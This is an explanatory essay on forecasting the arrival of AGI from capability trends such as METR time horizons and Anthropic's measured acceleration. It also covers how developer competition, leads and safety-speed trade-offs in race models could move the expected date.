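# Competition, testing time and social acceptance in forecasts of AGI

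## What a capability trend predicts and what it leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters mostly predict its arrival by capability extrapolation, which means plotting past measurements of what AI systems can do and extending the line until it reaches a level they are willing to count as AGI. There is good reason to use this method, since some of the measured trends have been fairly regular for years, but it leaves out the circumstances in which companies build, test and sell the technology.

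The term AGI is loosely defined. Some writers use it to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses narrower milestones. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate all white-collar work, which is close to the definition of AGI above. A forecast year for SAR is therefore not a forecast year for AGI, though the group expects AGI to follow SAR quickly.

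### From a trend to a year

The best-known measure is the task time horizon of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, METR pooled three sets of tasks because no single test is both easy enough to register the weak models of 2019 and hard enough to challenge recent ones. One set holds 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, holds research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR measures the difficulty of every task by the time human experts need. For each model, it then fits a curve of the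 chance of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists these time horizons at 50% success: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a logarithmic scale these lie near a straight line, so the horizon doubles at roughly equal intervals. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR revised its task set in early 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. The essay predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a large share of computing budgets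 and could no longer grow faster than the rest.

With a starting horizon H₀ at date t₀, a doubling time D and a threshold H*, the forecast date is

t* = t₀ + D × log₂(H* / H₀).

Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, reaching a threshold of one working month (160 hours) would take 3.7 doublings, and reaching one working year (2,000 hours) would take 7.4.

| Threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
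|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| One working year | May 2030 | April 2028 |

The dates span more than three years, though all start from the same measurement. Two forecasters can also agree on April 2028 while disagreeing about both the speed of progress and the level that amounts to AGI. METR's data are evidence about the doubling time, but they do not show which row, if either, amounts to AGI. For that reason, Second Thoughts objected in 2025 to readers who took METR's study as confirmation that AGI was five years off.

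Forecasters must also choose how reliably an AI has to complete the tasks. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter extrapolated the trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 at 80% success, with a doubling time of 125 days, and predicted one-month tasks in February 2029. Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 4 hours at 80% only a couple of months later. Extrapolating from that result with the same doubling time, and counting a month as 160 working hours, moves the milestone to about February 2028. Part of the difference may come from how the commenter counted a month, but a single new data point at the end of a short series can clearly shift the forecast by much of a year.

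The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number so that it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. The writer Ramez Naam likens it to an IQ score. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that, among models whose horizons METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Forecasters use this kind of relation to estimate horizons for models METR has not yet measured. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, converts the ECI gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the 50% horizon, from 12 hours to 87. The conversion assumes that a relation observed on shorter tasks still holds for tasks that take two working weeks, which no one had checked when the estimate appeared.

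Aggregate trends can also change for reasons that have little to do with technology. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) plots the combined revenue of the leading companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a steady three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it rose. Whether the industry has accelerated then depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing at that rate once it makes up most of the total.

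### Four dates

A forecast that "AGI arrives in 2028" may refer to any of four events, and different delays move each of them.

| Date | What happens | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | A developer first has a model with the capability inside the company | Scarce chips, long training runs, a pause, deliberate pacing |
| Announcement date | The developer tells the public what the model can do | Commercial secrecy, fear of helping rivals |
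| Release date | Customers can use the model | Safety testing, security work, government approval |
| Adoption date | A large part of the economy uses it | Cost, the reorganisation of work, refusal by workers or customers |

A delay to the capability date normally pushes back the other three. Delays further down the table don't change that model's capability date, but they can affect later models. Todd describes one way this can happen. Revenue pays for computing power, so a developer that releases a model late earns money from it later and has less to spend on the next one. A waiting period, which keeps a new model out of the developer's own research for a set time, would affect later models more directly.

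A developer can have a model for months before releasing it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, covered three internal models called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs had finished in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* None had been released to the public, so anyone who dated progress by public releases was more than three months behind on Model 2.

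The choice of date changes a trend's slope as well as its position. If the trend includes only public models, one can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise kept its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, found that reading defensible until the internal models were added. Including them raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic to about 1.9 times, from the 1.7 times the company had given in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

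### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That figure of 1.9 comes from the most detailed outside look so far at the pace of progress within a frontier developer, an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability yet reached. Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether the company's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of code and headcount, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items as too sensitive.

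METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The statistical evidence was that AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers and much less by working alone.

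A single doubling of the pace of progress would halve the remaining wait in the table above. A pace that kept rising would shorten it far more. Luisa Rodriguez, the host of a podcast episode on the report, describes such a path in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, where two years of progress take one year, the next two take six months, the next two take three months, and the next two take six weeks. That is eight years of progress at the old rate in less than two years. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in, and that it had little confidence in its current view.

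Readers cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of the conclusions but said that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. METR's staff did not all agree either, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating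 AI development amid slowdown calls*. Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

The part of the evidence that outsiders can examine has drawn several objections. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowance for that jump, the same scores show progress at about 1.4 times the old rate. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the one part of the analysis that was not redacted. That may well be true, but readers would have to accept the stronger argument without seeing it. Naam suggests that Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, which would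 make its own past an easy standard to beat. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to weaken it, and ended up convinced.

Productivity figures from inside the company are much larger but less informative. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up in proportion to its individual staff. Research output likewise does not rise in proportion to the amount of code written. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in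 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed.

METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and may be too low if automation spreads to more of the research. The evidence suggests that Anthropic has probably seen a real acceleration, by a factor of perhaps 1.4 to somewhat above 2. The company's own estimate has since moved towards the upper end of that range. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged this version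 "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic then stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

### Forecasts for 2027 and the record of real work

The assessment changed forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the group's forecasters now thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They took METR's figures to mean that AI by itself was speeding up progress about 1.7 times (the same number results if progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale). By that measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander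 and colleagues, 2025). The scenario's title refers to the year its writers considered most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

The revision was large compared with the group's earlier ones. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then Eli Lifland's median for SAR fell from about 2030 to 2027 in one step. METR's report was the largest single reason, so any errors in the report also affect the new date. The group also published in haste and said that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought errors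 large enough to undermine the main conclusions were very unlikely.

Others who read the same evidence made different forecasts. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that without a slowdown he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028. Shlegeris saw about a one-in-three chance that companies would build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026 and said the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. These forecasters belong to a small community that takes the risks of advanced AI very seriously, and several of them know one another well, so their agreement counts for less than the same agreement among strangers would.

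Naam objects to the measure itself. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its AI systems succeeded at internal research tasks of various lengths each month from January to July, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam found that the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The horizons inferred from the ECI were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

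Some gap was to be expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the codebase may finish the same task up to ten times faster. A fixed gap also wouldn't change a forecast much. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the faster pace in the table above and about three years at the slower one. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's measured horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the forecast date for real work will keep moving later even as benchmark scores rise. But the series is short, and researchers probably give the models harder jobs as the tools improve. That would hold the measured horizon down even while the models got better, and Naam's adjustment may not remove the effect.

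METR and Naam can both be right. METR limited its central estimate to well-specified tasks, and a company can double its pace on those while messy work lags behind. Because AGI is defined by most cognitive work, its arrival date depends on the messy tasks. The acceleration at Anthropic is good evidence that the capability trend has steepened, but there is also good evidence, from Naam's figures, that the trend has further to go than its benchmark values suggest.

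### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 carries a condition, and readers easily lose it. A conditional forecast holds only under a stated assumption, here that no one deliberately slows AI down by much. An all-things-considered forecast also weighs the chance that the assumption fails. If s is the probability of a substantial slowdown, then

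P(SAR by a date) = (1 − s) × P(SAR by that date without a slowdown) + s × P(SAR by that date with one).

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and puts the probability of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 47%. Accounting for a possible slowdown changes the forecast from "probably in 2027" to "probably later", even though the forecaster's beliefs about the technology are the same. Lifland and colleagues label their forecasts all-things-considered, presumably because they include judgement as well as a model's output. But the condition attached to those forecasts means they are not overall probabilities like the 47% above.

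The forecast assumes that developers will not pause or slow their work, and that condition may not hold. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The AI Futures Project, which made the forecast, itself argues that developers should urgently pause or pace their work if SAR is coming in 2027. If it persuades enough people, nobody will be able to judge whether the forecast was sound by checking if SAR arrived on the predicted date.

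A deliberate slowdown is one of several ways events can depart from the trend, and four factors account for most of them. The number of frontier developers affects how much money and effort goes into the race, how many approaches they try, and how thinly chips and researchers are spread. The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and it determines how long the leader can wait without losing its place. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap for others concerned this lead. Training and testing delay each release, and they also delay later models if a developer may not yet use the new one in its own research. Social acceptance is the willingness of the public, governments, workers and customers to let AI be built, released and used. A lack of it can stop a data centre or a product, while strong acceptance can bring money, permits and customers sooner than the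 trend implies.

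## How the number of developers changes the expected date

When several developers are trying to build AGI, a forecast of its arrival is a forecast of the first success among them. By chance alone, that success comes sooner when more of them try. The simplest model gives every developer the same constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that it succeeds given that it has not succeeded yet. The probability that one developer still has no AGI after t years is then e^(−ht). If n developers work independently, the probability that none of them has it is e^(−nht), and the expected time to the first success is

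E[T] = 1 / (nh).

If each developer has a hazard rate of 10% a year, one developer would need ten years on average, two would need five, and five would need two. The gains shrink quickly, since the second developer brings the expected date forward by five years and the sixth by only four months. If the developers are unequal, their hazard rates still add up, so a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's chance hardly moves the date.

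The formula assumes that each new developer brings its own chips, money and staff and takes none from the others. That is doubtful, at least for chips, because they are scarce.

### Dividing a fixed pool

Suppose instead that total resources R are fixed and that n developers share them equally. Let each developer's hazard rate be

h = a(R/n)^b,

where a is a constant and b describes how much size matters. A developer that doubles its resources multiplies its hazard rate by 2^b. The n hazard rates add up to aR^b × n^(1−b), so

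E[T] = n^(b−1) / (aR^b).

Now only b determines whether a split brings the date forward. The table gives a hypothetical example in which one developer with the whole pool would need ten years.

| Developers sharing the pool | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 7.1 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 20.0 |

Nobody has measured b well for AGI, and there are arguments for values both above and below 1. The size of training runs is a reason to concentrate money in one company. Five companies that can each afford a fifth of a run end up with five smaller models, which may be worth very little if AGI needs the full run. But dividing the money can allow more good ideas to be tried. A company tries its most promising ideas first, so extra money goes to worse ones, whereas a second company may back an approach that the first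 dismissed.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, with a similar pattern at other companies. Experiments are much easier to divide among companies than one enormous run, which suggests a lower b than the size of the largest runs would imply.

In practice b probably changes with scale. As a very small team grows, its chance of success rises more than proportionally, while a very large team's rises less. In that case the total hazard rate is highest when every developer is the size that gives the most chance of success per dollar, and the best number of developers is R divided by that size. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the computing power used in the largest language-model training runs is growing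 four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If the most efficient size of a developer grows as fast as its training runs, the number of developers that the world's chips can support at that size falls by roughly a third each year. That assumption is very uncertain, but it gives a reason to expect concentration to become more useful over time.

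### What the developers have in common

Independence is the first formula's least realistic assumption for AI. Suppose one developer would need ten years, six of them spent waiting for something no developer can speed up, such as a new generation of chips or an idea that has to come from outside. Adding developers shortens only the other four years, so five developers would need 6 + 4/5 = 6.8 years, whereas the simple formula gives two. If developers could find the missing idea themselves, extra teams would help, provided they tried different approaches. But the leading companies all build large language models and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may well overlook the same things.

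Developers also share suppliers. The five largest owners of AI chips (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI mainly rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, but each has since signed contracts with some of the other's suppliers. Google therefore both competes with Anthropic and supplies it. Further up the supply chain, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A failure at ASML would delay all developers at once, however many there were.

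Chinese developers add less independent effort than their number suggests. The podcast 80,000 Hours describes how they rent American chips in data centres abroad and train their models to imitate the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half of the gap between Chinese and American models and is worth as much as a fourfold increase in chips. A developer that relies mainly on distillation can stay a few months behind the leader without making the first AGI arrive much sooner.

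Secrecy causes the opposite problem. It makes developers' efforts more independent, but it also leads them to repeat one another's failures. If five equal developers each spend 40% of their resources on the same work, a single organisation could achieve the same results with 68% of their combined resources. Some repetition is useful, because a method that fails in one laboratory through bad execution can work in another. Publishing results avoids the wasteful repetition, but it draws all developers towards the approach that worked most recently.

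### What economists learned from innovation races

In the formulas so far, the number of developers does not affect how hard each one tries. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled this effect with n identical firms that each pay for research up front. A larger payment buys a higher hazard rate, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. As the number of firms grows, each is less likely to win and spends less, but the combined hazard rate still rises, so the expected date moves earlier. However, each firm spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its effort reduces the others' chances of winning. If very small research efforts are inefficient, too many firms also enter.

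In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) instead assume that a firm bears most of the cost year by year and stops when any firm succeeds. Strong rivals then shorten the period over which the firm must pay, so each firm spends more as the field grows, the reverse of the earlier result. The first success comes earlier because there are more firms and each tries harder. AI developers lie somewhere between the two models. Renting chips is a running cost, but multi-year contracts and data centres commit the money in advance. Not every economist accepts that the number of firms matters, as the title of Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* indicates.

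In both race models, new firms can buy research without taking it from existing ones. If resources are limited, the effect of rivalry on the date depends on how much extra investment it attracts. In the fixed-pool formula, dividing research among n developers does not delay the date if the split also enlarges the pool by a factor of n^((b−1)/b). For five developers and b = 1.3, which represents strong advantages to size, that factor is 1.45, so rivalry would bring the date forward if it raised total spending by more than 45%.

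A constant hazard rate is a questionable assumption because it implies that a developer with ten years of work behind it is no closer to success than one that started last week. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) discusses races in which past work counts, and the results are quite different. Where experience decides the outcome and luck plays little part, a follower that has dropped far enough behind may as well give up, and new entrants well behind the leader don't affect its pace. If luck matters more, a follower may spend heavily to catch up while the leader relies on the knowledge it already has.

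Additional developers also bring the expected date forward by less when progress accumulates. Suppose each of five developers would finish after ten years on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two years. The earliest would finish after about 7.7 years on average, compared with two years under constant hazard rates for the same ten-year average. Capabilities at the frontier have risen fairly steadily, which makes the smaller reduction more believable.

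Gilbert also explains why economic theory gives no single answer on whether competition encourages research. A monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own profits, which weakens its incentive to do so. But if rivals can freely copy an invention, each expects a smaller share of the benefit, and more competition may mean less research. AI fits the second case better than most industries because distillation works so well for copying models. That alone would suggest that a crowded field should cut its research spending, but spending has risen.

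The best-known empirical study, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), found that both effects operate. It used data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms listed in London, across 17 industries. It compared the number of patents in each industry, weighted by how often later patents cited them, with profit margins, treating low margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting first rose with competition and then fell. The paper's explanation is that closely matched firms innovate to escape competition, while laggards see little profit in catching up. Because innovation can itself change the degree of competition, the study also looked at changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and antitrust rulings, and found a similar pattern.

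That curve doesn't show the best number of AGI developers, because it measures competition by profit margins rather than by the number of firms. A market with two firms can be more competitive than one with ten that collude. When Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve kept its shape, but the sample was much smaller and the estimates were no longer statistically significant. Their distinction between close and distant rivals does apply to AI.

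### Who enters an AGI race

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) model which teams would take part in an AGI race. Every team pays for its effort, but only one can win. A team that puts in effort x, while its rivals put in y in total, wins with probability Px/(d + x + y), where P is the highest chance its technology could give it and d is the difficulty of the research. With the prize set at 1 and a cost of c per unit of effort, each team has a competition score of P/c − d. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, as long as it does not expect to lose money. In equilibrium, only the team with the highest score takes part, because it puts in so much effort that any weaker team would expect a loss.

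Suppose that c = 0.2 and d = 1 for two teams, with P = 0.6 for the stronger and 0.5 for the weaker. Their scores are 2 and 1.5. The stronger team spends 2 units and has a 40% chance of producing AGI, while the weaker stays out. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, it spends less and the weaker team enters. At the new equilibrium, the stronger team spends about 0.4 units and the weaker about 1.1, and the chance that either produces AGI falls to 32%, even though a second team has joined.

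The main addition of Naudé and Dimitri's model to the earlier economics is that the number of developers means little without knowing why they are in the race. Naudé and Dimitri also add a second prize, for useful AI that falls short of AGI, and find that it increases investment. A high enough tax on the winner reduces investment and can leave no one in the race. They expected the number of serious teams to stay small, perhaps half a dozen. The model does not include time, so it gives a probability of success but no date. Its strict prediction of a single participant has also failed, probably because sales of today's AI systems already pay so well that developers do not need to win the final prize.

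### The field in late 2026

Five developers stand out for their computing power. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, multiples of the power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and includes computing power used for research, training and running products. The last column gives each developer's share of the five developers' combined total.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share |
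|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

A stricter count, based on the quality of each developer's best model, would give two or three. In May, Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be still in the race but behind OpenAI and Anthropic at multi-step coding tasks, and described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. A looser count would add DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. China held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

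The order has probably changed since then. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing by the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic could afford this because its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Google and Meta depend less on AI revenue because they can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

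The pool of money for AI is not fixed yet. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for 2026. This growth is far above the 45% in the example, but rivalry among AGI developers cannot explain all of it. Much of the money meets demand from ordinary customers, and the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta is the clearest case of rivalry attracting money. When it fell behind, it offered researchers enormous pay instead of reducing its effort.

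A sixth developer could still draw chips away from uses such as advertising, but that supply won't last. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% within five years. Long before then, a newcomer would have to take most of its chips from other frontier developers, and the fixed-pool formula would describe the industry much better than it does now. There are already signs of scarcity. The hourly price of chip time rose about 30% in early 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough capacity to meet demand.

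The leading developers are closely matched. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks. These figures count models, so the lead also changes when a company beats its own record. Among the reasoning models Epoch AI lists, OpenAI's o1-mini lost the lead to OpenAI's o1, then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later.

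By Aghion and colleagues' account, such close rivals have strong reasons to innovate. Rivalry may also make them less careful. Frequent changes of lead are poor evidence that the developers work independently, because companies with the same methods and suppliers would also improve together and overtake one another by small margins.

### Mergers and exits

No two of the five developers have merged. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, now SpaceXAI, gave that developer a richer owner but did not change the number of teams. The fixed-pool formula can still give a rough idea of how a merger or exit would change the expected date. The table below uses the developers' shares of computing power at the end of 2025 and again assumes that one developer with all of it would need ten years.

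| Situation | b = 0.5 | b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, actual shares | 4.5 years | 15.9 years |
| SpaceXAI leaves and the others get its chips | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| SpaceXAI leaves and its chips go to other uses | 5.3 | 17.2 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind merge | 5.3 | 14.0 |

A developer's exit delays AGI in both columns only if its chips do not go to the remaining developers, and in a tight market they probably would. There is partial evidence of this from 2026, when SpaceXAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a stronger developer, for up to $15 billion a year, together with part of Colossus 2.

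Developers hold the top position in the index only briefly, which suggests that losing even a leading developer would delay AGI less than the formula implies. If the leader closed, the runner-up would probably reach the same capability within weeks or months, and would have the leader's customers, and perhaps much of its staff, to help it go further. A merger of all five would cause a longer delay, because it would also remove the rivalry that attracts so much of the investment.

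## How the gap between developers limits or allows delay

The runner-up that would replace a failed leader within weeks or months could just as quickly overtake a leader that chose to wait. A developer's lead therefore limits how long it can delay and still be first. A developer six months ahead can use up to six months for testing, security or alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend). With a lead of only two weeks, it has at most two weeks for this work, and even that delay will look risky if it isn't sure how far ahead it is.

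A developer can use this time only once. If it holds back three models in a row by two months each, it has used up its six months, unless its rivals also slow down or it works on the next model while the last one waits. Even a developer with a wide lead may choose not to delay because it wants to keep its advantage and the customers that come with it. But a developer with a narrow lead could lose it by delaying, which is one reason to expect AGI sooner in a closely matched field.

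### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

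A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

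s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses a safety of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility would cut the risk to 40%. The follower creates the danger even though it never builds anything in this example, because the leader must keep safety low enough that the follower could not profit from overtaking it.

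With more teams, the best two are usually closer together. Their average gap with n teams is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range μ for two teams and a sixth for five. The table shows the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
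| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to respond, whereas a team that does not know its position gains only a little from each cut in safety. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety most, because they expect to lose otherwise. As a result, adding teams can lower the risk, although it usually raises it. When capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

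AI developers are probably nearest to the bottom row. They can test one another's public AI models within hours of release, but not the models that a rival keeps to itself. The theoretical model does not include time, so it cannot be used to date AGI. It also assumes that precautions only slow a developer down and that a follower cannot learn from the leader. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because a careless developer may have to stop work after an accident and followers learn a great deal from leaders.

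### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, dropped the first of those assumptions and let the race run for many rounds. Teams need W rounds of work to reach a final prize B, and whoever finishes a round first also gets a smaller benefit b. Precautions reduce a careful team's payoff in every round. A careless team works v times as fast, but with probability p it has a setback and loses everything it has gained. It may also lose a round's benefit if others discover its carelessness. Some teams are always careful, some are always careless, and others start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, teams imitate whichever behaviour has the highest payoff.

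In a short race, where B/W is much larger than b, the final prize decides everything. Careless teams collect it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so the teams do better as a group if all are careful whenever

p > 1 − 1/v.

Imitation makes the careful strategies win only at a higher risk,

p > 1 − 1/(3v),

because a careful team that meets a careless one gets nothing. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, every team would be better off if all were careful, but the careless ones take over. Above 78% self-interest is enough to keep them careful. Below 33% Han and colleagues find that speed is best for the group, and that regulation would do harm.

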